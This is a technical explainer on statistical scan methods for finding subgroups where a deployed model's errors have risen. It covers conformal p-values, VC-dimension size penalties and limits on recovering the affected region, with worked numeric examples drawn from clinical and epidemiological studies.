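# Finding the subgroups where a deployed model fails: scan methods and the limits on recovering them

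## Why a model's average accuracy can hide a failing group

Subgroup scanning uses statistical methods to find the part of a model's input space (all the inputs it might receive) where its errors have risen. The methods apply to deployed models, such as those in use at a hospital or a bank, whose incoming data can drift away from their training data. The people who run these models mostly monitor average performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who check medical models manually and occasionally, usually looking at average performance. It cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

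Suppose a model is right on 93% of 10,000 cases, and equally so in every group. Then a hospital replaces the scanner that produces 5% of the images, and on those 500 cases accuracy falls to 73%. Overall accuracy is now

0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 73% = 92%.

Errors in the affected group have risen from 35 to 135, but overall accuracy has fallen by only one point. In a smaller test set of 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is about 0.8 points, so a one-point drop could easily be noise. Among the 50 affected cases, the standard deviation is 3.6 points and accuracy falls by 20 points, so the failure is easy to see for anyone who knows which 50 cases to check.

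Gaps this large occur in practice. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 on 22,281 test images, and no group they formed from recorded attributes, such as age, race or the direction of the X-ray, fell below 0.80. When they clustered the images by learned features, one of the 15 groups had an accuracy of 0.61, because the model labelled nearly every image in it positive. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, reports one with 92.34% accuracy overall and 65.91% in its worst subgroup. These gaps were measured at a single time, whereas the scanner example is a decline over time, but an average can hide both.

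### Too few groups, or too many

Computing accuracy separately for a short list of known groups can still miss a failing subgroup. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, in which a population is split evenly by race (black or white) and, independently, by gender. A classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get the label, yet every black man gets it and no black woman does. Similarly, a model that is always wrong about two of these four combinations, such as black men and white women, and always right about the other two would have 50% accuracy for each race and each gender.

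The same pattern appears in real data, though it is less extreme. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) breaks down predictions of hospital deaths by 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Sensitivity, the share of actual deaths that the model predicted, ranged from 0.333 to 1.000 across them. Some of that spread comes from combinations with very few patients, but the larger combinations also differed from the single-attribute figures. A list of groups can also use only the attributes that somebody recorded. The X-ray collection that Bissoto and colleagues used has more than 80 annotated factors, yet two of the groups they discovered had similar profiles on those factors and differed by six points in accuracy.

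Checking every group would produce many false alarms. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) counts the groups an auditor can form by choosing any set of values for each feature, such as two age bands and three districts. Four features with five values each give 31⁴ = 923,521 groups, and a fifth feature raises the number past 28 million. Even if nothing is wrong with the model, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 46,000 of the 923,521 groups. If any set of people can count as a group, checking them all becomes meaningless because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one of those groups is the set of people the model misclassified. Accuracy in that group is zero for any imperfect model, however good.

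Epidemiologists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the 1990s the US Congress ordered an investigation of breast cancer on Long Island, and included the two northeastern counties with the highest death rates in 1983–1987 among those with at least 30 cases: Schoharie in New York and Tolland in Connecticut. In *Breast Cancer Clusters in the Northeast United States*, Kulldorff, Feuer and colleagues (1997) examined the following five years and found that deaths were 19.8% below the expected number in Schoharie and 16.3% below in Tolland. They use the term preselection bias for picking the worst of 245 counties and then treating its figures as if the county had been chosen in advance.

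A scan is a compromise between the two. It fixes a large but structured collection of groups in advance, searches all of it, and compares the score of the highest-scoring group with the top score expected by chance among that many groups.

### Detecting, recovering and repairing

Three tasks hide in the phrase "finding where the model fails". *Detection* means deciding whether any affected region exists, without having to say where. *Recovery* means naming the region. *Repair* means changing the model so that it works there again, for instance by refitting it on cases from the region. Ali, Cauchois and Duchi (2021), in *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model*, the main theoretical work on scanning for model failures, treat all three, under the names detection, identification and refitting. (Their detection procedure does a little more than the definition here asks: it tests every region on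 a fixed list and limits the expected share of false discoveries.)

A failure can be detectable even when the failing group can't be recovered. In the scanner example, accuracy over all 10,000 cases falls from 93% to 92%, which is almost four standard deviations if the old figure is known precisely. The average alone is then enough to show that something broke, but not to identify the failing group.

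Repairing the model depends heavily on identifying the failing group accurately. In the simplified setting that Ali and colleagues analyse, they correct every case in the reported region by the region's average error. If half of the reported cases are outside the failing group, the correction is about half the size that the failing cases need, and it makes the predictions for the other cases worse.

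Dolin and colleagues put the stages in the same order and list the middle one, identifying the affected subgroup, as an open problem. They define it as a search for the group with the largest fall in performance among all groups above a minimum size. On finite data, the search must also restrict the shape of the groups. Otherwise, if the minimum is 50 cases and the model made 800 errors, the search can pick 50 errors from all over the input space and return them as a group.

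### Regions, region families and VC dimension

A *region* is a subset of the input space, such as "patients aged 60 to 75". The word also refers to the test cases that fall in that subset. A *region family* is the set of regions that a scan may consider, such as all age intervals or all circles on a map.

The standard measure of a family's richness is its *VC dimension*, written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can split in every possible way, meaning that for each subset of the points, some region in the family contains that subset and leaves out the rest.

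Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given any two points, an interval can contain neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both. Intervals can't pick out every combination of any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two must also contain the middle one. The family of all subsets can pick out every combination of any number of points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

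The dimension matters because it caps the number of different answers a scan can give. On n test cases, a family of dimension d can pick out at most

$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

different sets of cases, which for fixed d grows roughly like nᵈ. Ten cases in a row contain 56 sets that an interval can pick out (the empty set included), against 1,024 subsets in all. For 1,000 cases the numbers are 500,501 and a figure with 302 digits. Half a million chances of a false alarm is a lot, but a statistical test can allow for it. Kearns and colleagues accordingly take bounded VC dimension as the way out of their own paradox: with enough data, the statistical side of the audit becomes easy, though the computation may not.

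They also criticize Zhang and Neill for trying to audit "all possible" subgroups and so risking overfitting. This criticism seems a little harsh. Splitting 20 points in every possible way takes 2²⁰ groups, about 1.05 million, so the family of 923,521 groups described above has a VC dimension of at most 19. That family is rich but far from unlimited, and Zhang and Neill adjust their significance test to account for the search.

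A scan that searches only a restricted family of regions can miss the exact group for which a model fails. If the model fails for patients aged 20 to 25 and for those aged 70 to 75, a scan limited to single age intervals can only return one of the two groups or a range that also includes everyone between them. Ali and colleagues assume in their recovery theorems that the true region belongs to the family, but in a real audit this assumption is a guess about the shape of the failure.

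### How wrong is the reported region?

Write k for the number of test cases in the truly affected region R*, and R̂ for the region that a method reports. The *recovery error* is the number of cases wrongly included or wrongly left out, divided by k:

$$\frac{|\hat R \,\triangle\, R^*|}{k}$$

Take ten patients in order of age, numbered 1 to 10, of whom patients 4 to 7 are affected, so that k = 4.

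| Reported region | Wrongly left out | Wrongly included | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 4 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients 5 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nobody | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

Reporting nobody always gives a recovery error of exactly 1, so a method with an error near 1 does about as well as reporting nobody, and a careless method can have an error above 1.

Recovery theorems describe what happens as the number of cases grows. *Exact recovery* means that the reported region contains exactly the affected cases, with probability tending to 1. The weaker *almost exact recovery* means that the recovery error tends to zero, though some cases may still be wrongly included or left out. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (Wu and Xu, 2018), a survey of problems in which a structure is hidden in random noise, defines both alongside detection. *Recovery of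 Planted Subgraphs* (2026) uses the same notion of almost exact recovery for hidden patterns in networks.

A method can recover a region almost exactly even as the number of cases it misplaces grows. Suppose it misplaces 10 cases when k is 100, 100 when k is 10,000, and 1,000 when k is a million. Its recovery error falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. Exact recovery requires an error below 1/k, because a single misplaced case already produces an error of 1/k.

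When the failing group is an interval, the hard cases are at its boundary. If a model fails for everyone aged 60 to 75, thousands of neighbouring cases show that a 67-year-old patient belongs to the group, but whether the youngest affected patient belongs depends almost entirely on that patient's own noisy result. More data locate the boundary more precisely, but also add new patients right beside it. Exact recovery of the group therefore needs a stronger signal than almost exact recovery. For the related problem of picking out the few variables that carry a signal, *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) derives separate conditions for exact and "almost full" recovery, each with its own transition from impossible to possible. Ali and colleagues bound the recovery error, which guarantees almost exact recovery where the bound shrinks to zero, and exact recovery only if it drops below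 1/k. Almost exact recovery is usually enough for deciding where to retrain a model, but a hospital that has to recall every affected patient needs exact recovery.

Kulldorff and colleagues found clusters with uncertain borders on their cancer map, and they refer only to a cluster's "approximate location". Their strongest cluster ran from New York City to Philadelphia and had a log likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence for a raised rate, of 35.7. A smaller cluster, covering Philadelphia and part of New Jersey, scored 34.4, so a few deaths in different places could have changed the border.

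### From disease maps to model errors

Scanning began in the 1960s, when the statistician Joseph Naus studied how many randomly placed points a window of fixed length can contain as it slides along a line. Martin Kulldorff and Neville Nagarwalla extended the idea to maps in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995), with a test that can find clusters of any size, anywhere in the study area, regardless of administrative borders.

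The breast cancer study applied the method to 58,943 deaths. A circle is centred on each county in turn and grows from nothing until it holds half the population. The method compares the death rate inside each circle with the rate outside, and keeps the circle with the strongest evidence of a raised rate. That circle, the New York–Philadelphia cluster, had a death rate 7.4% higher than the rest of the Northeast. *An up to date review of scan statistics*, by Abolhassani and Prates, describes the same method in general terms, as moving a window over a region to look for a concentration that chance does not explain. In a newer use, *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics*, by Rakib, Ashton and colleagues (2026), scans every interval of a radio telescope's signal for instrument faults.

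The same scan can use age and income as coordinates instead of longitude and latitude, and count a model's mistakes instead of deaths. Zhang and Neill scanned a model's errors this way in 2016. Ali and colleagues later applied the scan to a deployed model that worked during one period but may not in a later one, and proved how well any method can recover the affected region.

They also needed a new baseline. Kulldorff and colleagues could calculate the expected number of deaths in each county from population and age. Zhang and Neill used the classifier's own predicted probabilities as the expectation. Ali and colleagues use a *calibration set*, labelled cases from the period when the model was known to work, and rank each new error against the errors in that set. Computing this rank, a conformal p-value, requires no assumption about what the model's errors normally look like.

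## Turning model errors into comparable scores

A scan adds up evidence over many cases, so every case needs a score on a common scale. Raw errors work poorly as scores because a few large ones can dominate the total. For example, a model that predicts how long patients stay in hospital may miss by half a day for most of them and by three weeks for a few. Ali and colleagues therefore convert each error's rank in the calibration set to the scale of a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

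### From an error to a Z-score

The auditor starts by choosing an *error score*, a number s(x, y) that increases with the model's error on input x with true answer y. For a model that predicts a quantity, the usual choice is the absolute residual, the distance between the prediction and the truth. For a classifier, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. It is close to 0 when the model was confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Scoring right answers 0 and wrong answers 1 also works, but it discards how wrong the model was.

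Next, the auditor computes the score for each of the m calibration cases. A test case with score S then gets the value

$$\pi = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \le S\}}{m+1} - U,$$

where U is a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1/(m+1). This is the *conformal p-value*. Large values mean large errors here. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, and many others use the reverse direction, with small values for suspicious cases.

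The last step gives the *Z-score*, Z = Φ⁻¹(π). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose m = 99, and the model predicts a stay of 4 days for a patient who stays 9.2 days. The error score is 5.2. If 94 of the calibration scores are below 5.2 and 5 are above it, the fraction is (1 + 94)/100 = 0.95. If the random draw is 0.004, then π = 0.946 and Z = 1.61.

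Without the random draw, an error larger than all 99 calibration errors would get π = 1 and an infinite Z-score. With the draw, π falls between 0.99 and 1, and Z averages 2.67, whether the error is slightly larger than the others or a hundred times larger. A small calibration set therefore limits the average score an extreme error can get. With 999 calibration cases, the average for an error larger than all of them rises to 3.37.

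### Why the rank is uniform when nothing has changed

The proof needs only *exchangeability*. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) defines random variables as exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution the same. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, so if nothing has changed, the m calibration scores and the test score are too.

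We assume for now that no two scores are equal. Exactly one of the m + 1 scores is then third smallest, so their chances of being third smallest add up to 1. By exchangeability those chances are equal, so each is 1/(m+1). The same argument applies to every other position, so the test score is equally likely to hold any position from smallest to largest.

Before the random draw, then, π takes each of the values 1/(m+1), 2/(m+1), …, 1 with equal probability. Subtracting U spreads each value evenly over the gap below it, which makes π uniform between 0 and 1. And since

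$$P(Z \le z) = P(\pi \le \Phi(z)) = \Phi(z),$$

the Z-score is standard normal. None of this depends on the shape of the error distribution or on how the deployed model works. It does depend on the model not having trained on the calibration cases. If it had, their errors would be too small, and new cases would look bad from the first day.

Ties need some care. Suppose that the score is 0 for right and 1 for wrong, and that the model got 93 of the 99 calibration cases right. The formula above counts ties as "at or below", so a correct prediction would get a π between 0.93 and 0.94 and a Z-score of about 1.5, as if something had gone wrong. The remedy is to break ties at random. If a calibration scores are below the test score and e are equal to it, then

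$$\pi = \frac{a + (e+1)V}{m+1},$$

with V drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A correct prediction now lands anywhere from 0 to 0.94, and a wrong one between 0.93 and 1. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that this version is exactly uniform however many ties there are. When there are none, it gives the same distribution as the first formula. Kuchibhotla breaks ties by adding a tiny amount of noise to every score before ranking.

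Each test case must get its own independent draw, regardless of its score. Giving the more extreme draws to the larger errors keeps cases in the same gap in order, but it can push the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms) well above its intended limit. Deng and Fu simulated this with 19 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, flagging individual cases with a limit of 5%. The actual rate was 36%, compared with 2.4% for independent draws.

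### When the true answer is only partly known

In many deployments, nobody ever learns the full correct answer. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that ranks products for a grocery. When a customer buys one kind of milk, the grocery learns the top of that customer's ranking but not the order of the other brands. It knows only a set W of answers that contains the true one.

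Their solution is the *minimum score*, the smallest error score over all answers that are still possible:

$$s_{\min}(x, W) = \min_{y \in W} s(x, y).$$

Suppose a model predicts a review's star rating, and gives probability 0.50 to four stars and 0.15 to three. The true rating is three, so the full score would be −log 0.15 = 1.90. If the auditor knows only that the rating is three, four or five, the minimum score is −log 0.50 = 0.69, which is the score if the true rating is the most probable candidate, four stars.

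The minimum score is a function of the input and the set. If these input-set pairs are exchangeable between the two periods, so are the scores, and the ranking works as before, by the same proof.

However, the pairs, including their sets, have to be exchangeable, so the labels must be collected the same way throughout, or the scan will pick up changes in labelling. If reviewers start giving vaguer answers, the sets grow, the minimum scores fall, and the scan can miss a real failure. More precise answers raise the scores even when the model performs as well as before.

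A better score can't fully make up for the missing information, because partial labels alone can't distinguish the true answer from the other possible ones. Cauchois and colleagues consider methods that learn only from partial labels and output a set of answers guaranteed to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability, whatever the data distribution. They prove that these sets must, on average, include even the least likely member of W with at least 90% probability.

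Ali and colleagues tried the minimum score on Amazon reviews, replacing exact ratings with ranges. They retrained the model on data from the region the scan found, and compared this with retraining on data near the individually worst cases. The scan kept its small advantage when the ranges contained 1.2 ratings on average. When they contained 1.5, retraining near the worst cases, the simpler method, did as well or better for the larger regions.

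### Ranking against everyone, or against the same region

Suppose the patient with the error of 5.2 days is over 80, and the model has always been bad at predicting stays for this group. Of the 99 calibration cases, 19 are over 80, including all five with larger errors. The patient's error exceeds 14 of these 19, so its fraction within the group is (1 + 14)/20 = 0.75. The random draw, scaled to steps of 1/20 instead of 1/100, lowers this to 0.73, which gives a Z-score of 0.61, compared with 1.61 when all 99 cases were used. Most of the apparent evidence of a failure came from the model's usual difficulty with patients over 80.

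Ali and colleagues rank errors within regions when they test a fixed list of regions for change, and globally when they try to recover a single affected region. A scan of global ranks looks for the region where current errors are large compared with the model's normal errors overall, so it can select a region that was always hard to predict. In an experiment on satellite images, they worried that large groups might be harder to predict and pull the scan towards regions too big to be useful, so they capped the region's size. The cap keeps the reported region small, but it could still be one that was always hard to predict.

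Ranking errors within the region removes the effect of any difficulty that was already there, but it makes the scores depend on the region. A patient aged 82 has one Z-score as a member of "over 80" and another as a member of "over 75", so the scan can't use one fixed list of scores. Each region also needs its own calibration cases. With only four, the error on an unaffected test case exceeds all four calibration errors one time in five. Even if the model fails so completely in that region that every test error exceeds all four, the Z-scores average only 1.40.

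Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, ran into both problems with forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used the ranks of past errors to draw bands around the forecasts, aiming to contain 95% of outcomes. For patients with high scores on a dementia severity scale, bands based on everyone's errors contained only 87.5%. Bands based on this group's own errors contained only 72.5%, because there were so few of those errors. The group's coverage reached 95% once they pooled its held-out errors from the other splits of the data, which raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to about 78. An auditor with few calibration cases in a region should probably try this kind of pooling before giving up on within-region ranks. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) offers a compromise between ranking against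 all cases and ranking only within the region, with p-values that give more weight to calibration cases near the test case.

Even a rise in the within-region ranks need not mean that the model has become worse for anyone. Say that half of the patients over 80 are frail, with an average error of 3 days, and the others have an average error of 1 day. The group's average is 2. If the share of frail patients rises to 80%, the average becomes 2.6, although the model is exactly as good as before for both kinds of patient. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate the two effects. Write ℓ₀(x) and ℓ₁(x) for the expected error at input x before and after the change, and E₀ and E₁ for averages over the cases in region R in each period. Then

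$$E_1[\ell_1] - E_0[\ell_0] = E_1[\ell_1 - \ell_0] + \big(E_1[\ell_0] - E_0[\ell_0]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the rise in error for the same inputs, and the bracket is the effect of a different mix of inputs. In the example, the first term is 0 and the bracket is 0.6.

### The Gaussian model

To prove how well a scan can recover a region, Ali and colleagues assume that the Z-scores follow a simple pattern. Cases in the affected region R* have a raised mean μ, and all others have mean 0:

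$$Z_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2) \text{ for } i \in R^*, \qquad Z_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2) \text{ for } i \notin R^*.$$

Here N(μ, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The cases are independent, the variance is known, and μ is positive but unknown. Ranking makes σ equal to 1 when nothing has changed, but the theory allows any value. Only the *signal-to-noise ratio* μ/σ matters.

Medical statisticians use a similar model, the binormal model, for diagnostic tests. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* describes it as assuming that some increasing transformation makes the test results of healthy people standard normal, and those of sick people normal with another mean and standard deviation. The Gaussian model also requires both groups to have the same standard deviation. With this restriction, a formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric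 ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives Φ(μ/(σ√2)) as the chance that a random affected case outscores a random unaffected one.

| μ/σ | Chance that an affected case outscores an unaffected one | Share of affected cases above the level that 5% of unaffected cases exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 13% |
| 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% |

At a ratio of 0.5, a single case provides almost no evidence about whether it belongs to the affected region, so a scan has to combine evidence from many such cases.

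Ali and colleagues call the Gaussian model stylized, and real Z-scores depart from it in several ways. Ranking makes the Z-scores of unaffected cases normal, but not necessarily those of affected cases. If the logarithm of the error is normal with standard deviation 0.7, and a failure doubles every error in the region, then with a large calibration set the Z-scores there stay normal and shift up by log 2/0.7 = 0.99. But if a new scanner ruins a quarter of its images and leaves the rest alone, the Z-scores form two separate clumps. With m = 99, and ruined images that outscore every calibration case, their mean in the region is 0.67 and their variance is 2.1. The Gaussian model also gives every affected case the same μ, while a real failure may be worse at the centre of a region than at its edge.

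The Gaussian model assumes a mean of 0 at every location outside the region, including those that were always hard to predict. The proof of uniformity doesn't guarantee this, because it covers a test case drawn from the whole population. Global ranks satisfy the assumption if the error score has the same distribution for every input while the deployed model is working. Dividing each residual by its expected size for that kind of input brings the score closer to this condition.

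Independence fails as well, because all test cases share one calibration set. If that set contains unusually many easy cases, every test case ranks too high. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) gives the exact joint distribution of the ranks for unaffected cases. The 99 calibration scores leave 100 gaps, and the first test case falls into each with probability 1/100. The gap it falls into is probably wide, so the second test case falls into the same gap with probability 2/101, against 1/101 for each other gap. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two such ranks is 1/(m+2), where m is the number of calibration scores, or about 0.01 here. This is tiny for one pair, but the effect adds up over a large region.

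For a fixed calibration set, the test ranks are independent but no longer exactly uniform. Deng and Fu ranked 200,000 unchanged cases against a fixed set of 500, and 5.7% of them fell in the most extreme 5%. Smaller sets are noisier. An error larger than exactly 95% of normal errors should have a Z-score of 1.64. By their variance formula, its rank among 99 calibration cases has a standard deviation of 0.022, so its Z-score can easily be anywhere from 1.43 to 1.84. The random draw accounts for less than 2% of that variance. The rest comes from which cases happen to be in the calibration set, and only more calibration cases can reduce it.

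An auditor can at least reproduce this dependence exactly. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that when nothing has changed and there are no ties, the ranks have the same joint distribution for every dataset and error score. The auditor can therefore simulate it by drawing m + n random numbers between 0 and 1 and ranking each of the last n among the first m.

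## The scan statistic and its penalty for region size

Once every test case has a Z-score, the scan needs a single number for each region. The total is unsuitable because its random variation grows with the region: over 1,000 unaffected cases, it has a standard deviation of about 32σ. The average has the opposite problem, since it varies most in the smallest regions. Ali and colleagues use the total divided by the square root of the number of cases,

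$$Z_R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|R|}} \sum_{i \in R} Z_i,$$

where |R| is the number of test cases in R.

The variances of independent scores add, so the total over an unaffected region has variance |R|σ². Dividing the total by √|R| divides its variance by |R|, so the variance is σ² whatever the region's size. In the affected region R*, each of the k cases adds μ on average, so the mean of the regional score is kμ/√k = μ√k. With the same μ, four times as many affected cases double the mean score.

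For any other region, the mean is

$$\mu\sqrt{k} \cdot \frac{|R \cap R^*|}{\sqrt{|R|\,|R^*|}}.$$

The fraction measures how well R overlaps with R*, and equals 1 only if the two are identical. It is 0.71 for a region that contains half of the affected cases and nothing else, and also for one that contains all of them plus an equal number of unaffected cases. The true region therefore has the highest average score, and a scan picks the wrong region only because of noise.

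A likelihood ratio test leads to the same formula, as Walther (2021) explains for intervals in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*. If the mean in R is μ instead of 0, the log-likelihood changes by (μ∑Zᵢ − |R|μ²/2)/σ². The best-fitting μ is the region's average score, and substituting it gives Z_R²/(2σ²).

The noise level is the same for every region only if the scores are independent. Scores that share a calibration set of m cases are slightly correlated, which raises the variance of Z_R to about σ²(1 + |R|/m). For a region of 1,000 cases, the variance is about 1.1σ² with 10,000 calibration cases and 2σ² with 1,000. The calibration set should therefore be several times larger than the largest region in the family.

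### Why the plain maximum picks tiny regions

A scan that reports the region with the highest Z_R will report one even when nothing is wrong, and that region is usually tiny.

Suppose n = 10,000 test cases are sorted by age, σ = 1, and the region family is all age intervals. Each single case is an interval, and the highest of 10,000 independent standard normal scores averages 3.85. Only ten intervals of 1,000 cases fit without overlapping, and the highest of their scores averages 1.54. There are thousands of other intervals of that length, but each overlaps heavily with at least one of these ten and has a similar score, so they raise the maximum much less than thousands of independent scores would. Walther's general rule is that the highest score among intervals of w cases is close to √(2 log(n/w)) when n/w is large.

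| Cases in the interval | Intervals that fit side by side | Average of their highest score | √(2 log(n/\|R\|)) | Penalty √(2 log(en/\|R\|)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.35 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.57 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Suppose the model fails on an interval of 1,000 cases, with μ = 0.1. The expected score of this interval is 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.16, which is very high for an interval of its length but lower than the 3.85 that the best single case reaches by chance. The failing interval outscores the best single case only about one time in four.

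One common remedy, according to *Optimal Inference with a Multidimensional Multiscale Statistic* (2018), is to scan only a range of sizes that contains the true size. This works if the auditor has a good idea of how large the failing region is, but auditors rarely do.

### Subtracting what chance can produce

A more general remedy is to subtract from each region's score roughly the highest score that regions of that size reach by chance. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) describes this as putting the sizes on an equal footing. For intervals, the usual amount to subtract is √(2 log(en/|R|)), shown in the last column of the table. Walther traces this type of penalty to a 2001 paper by Lutz Dümbgen and Vladimir Spokoiny.

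With the penalty, the affected interval in the example has an expected score of 3.16 − 2.57 = 0.59, and the best single case averages 3.85 − 4.52 = −0.67. The affected interval scores higher than the best single case nearly nine times in ten.

Walther calls the penalty nearly a "free lunch" because helping large regions hardly hurts small ones. Without a penalty, every region has to exceed the highest score that the single cases produce by chance. Large regions almost never reach that score by chance, so the scan can lower their threshold a good deal while barely raising the threshold for small regions.

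Kou (2018), in *Identifying the Support of Rectangular Signals in Gaussian Noise*, compared the two scans on simulated sequences of 10,000 values. The penalized scan located the raised interval much better than the plain scan when the interval was 1,000 values long, but only slightly better when it was 100 long. This fits Kou's theory, in which the plain scan needs μ√k to exceed √(2 log n) whatever the interval's length k, and the penalized scan needs it to exceed √(2 log(en/k)). At k = 1,000, these limits are μ = 0.136 and μ = 0.081, and the example's 0.1 lies between them. At k = 100, they are closer in proportion, at 0.43 and 0.33.

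### The rule for any region family

Ali and colleagues extend the penalty to any family with a finite VC dimension d. Their rule reports the region that maximizes

$$Z_R - C\sigma\sqrt{d\,\log\frac{en}{\max(|R|,\,d)}}.$$

The factor σ puts the penalty on the same scale as the noise. The ratio n/|R| makes the penalty larger for small regions. The number e ≈ 2.718 keeps the logarithm from falling below 1, so even the full test set has a penalty of Cσ√d. C is a positive constant that the theory does not specify.

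The factor d reflects the number of substantially different regions. Moving one end of a 1,000-case interval by ten cases hardly changes its score, so including both versions adds little to the chance of a false alarm. The relevant count is the smallest number of regions needed for every region in the family to be within t cases of one of them. Ali and colleagues use a bound by the mathematician David Haussler, in which the logarithm of this number is at most about d log(en/(t + d)). If t is a fixed fraction of |R|, this is the expression under the square root, up to constants. The square root appears because the highest of N independent normal scores is about √(2 log N).

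The penalty uses the maximum of |R| and d, so it stops growing once regions are smaller than d. It needs no further increase because the VC dimension limits the whole family to at most (en/d)ᵈ different sets of cases, and the logarithm of that number is at most d log(en/d).

Intervals have d = 2, and with C = 1 the rule gives the interval penalty from the table. The only difference is that an interval containing one case is treated as if it contained two, which lowers its penalty from 4.52 to 4.36.

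The penalty for a region's size corrects for the number of candidate regions of that size, which need not fall as regions grow. Liu and Arias-Castro (2019), in *A Multiscale Scan Statistic for Adaptive Submatrix Localization*, search a data table, such as the activity of genes under different conditions, for a block of raised values made up of any rows and any columns. A table of 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 single cells but about 3 × 10²⁶ blocks of ten rows and ten columns, so their penalty rises from 6.1 for a single cell to 11.8 for a ten-by-ten block. If the rows and columns had to be adjacent, as in a rectangle on a map, Kou's penalty for a ten-by-ten block would be only 3.35.

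### Comparison with unpenalized maximum likelihood

A standard alternative is to fit every candidate region by maximum likelihood and choose among the fits with Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE). The fit for region R predicts the region's average score inside R and zero outside. SURE estimates how far the fit is from the true means. It takes the squared misfit to the data and adds 2σ² for each number the fit estimates.

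Every region's fit estimates one number, the average, so the addition is the same for all of them. The misfit is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i^2 - Z_R^2,$$

and SURE therefore selects the region with the largest Z_R². This is the plain scan again, except that it also accepts regions with unusually low scores. SURE allows for the estimated average but not for the search through many regions.

Ali and colleagues show the effect of omitting the penalty with a deliberately extreme family of regions, which contains every single case and the full test set but nothing in between. In their example the model fails everywhere, so the full set is the true region. The SURE-based method, which has no penalty, finds it only if μ is at least of order σ√(log n / n), while the penalized rule needs μ only of order σ/√n. The SURE-based method therefore needs a signal larger by a factor of about √(log n), which is about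 3 for 10,000 cases.

The exact numbers differ somewhat because the theory ignores constants. With n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the full set has an expected score of 100μ. The most extreme single score averages about 4.0 in absolute value, so the SURE-based method needs μ ≈ 0.040 for an even chance of choosing the full set. This family also has VC dimension 2, and with C = 1 the penalties are 4.36 for a single case and 1.41 for the full set. After these penalties, the full set's expected score equals that of the highest-scoring single case when 100μ = 3.85 − 4.36 + 1.41 = 0.90, or μ ≈ 0.009.

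The advantage is this large only because the affected region is as large as possible. Kou's two limits get closer to each other as k shrinks, and the penalty gives almost no advantage for a failure that affects only a handful of cases. Ali and colleagues also suggest that SURE may be useful where the rise in error differs from case to case.

### What happens if C is too low or too high

The penalized rule needs neither μ nor k, because it uses the region's own average in place of μ and bases the penalty on the size of each candidate rather than the size of the true region. Kou contrasts this with an earlier method for intervals, the likelihood ratio selector, whose user has to set a maximum length in advance and can miss the signal if that maximum is wrong. The auditor still has to supply d, σ (which is 1 for ranked scores) and C.

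C is harder to choose. Ali and colleagues prove that some universal constant works, but they don't calculate it. Their proof needs C to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh chance fluctuations at every region size at once. But the signal that the proof requires also grows with C, so an auditor can't choose a huge value just to be safe.

If C is too low, the scan again favors tiny regions. In the example with 1,000 affected cases and μ = 0.1, the true region scores lower than the best single case when C is below about 0.35.

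If C is too high, the scan reports regions that are far too large. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 cases are affected, with μ = 0.5. Their region has an expected score of 5 and a penalty of 3.35C, while the full test set has an expected score of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.41C. For C above 2.3, the full set has the higher expected score after subtracting the penalty. The scan then reports 9,900 unaffected cases along with the 100 affected ones, for a recovery error of 99. A cap on region size, which Ali and colleagues use in some experiments for other reasons, would limit this error.

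Even for simple families, C = 1 can be larger than necessary. Upright rectangles on a map have VC dimension 4, so C = 1 gives a penalty of √(4 log(en/|R|)). Kou proves that √(2 log(en/|R|)) is enough, which corresponds to C of about 0.71.

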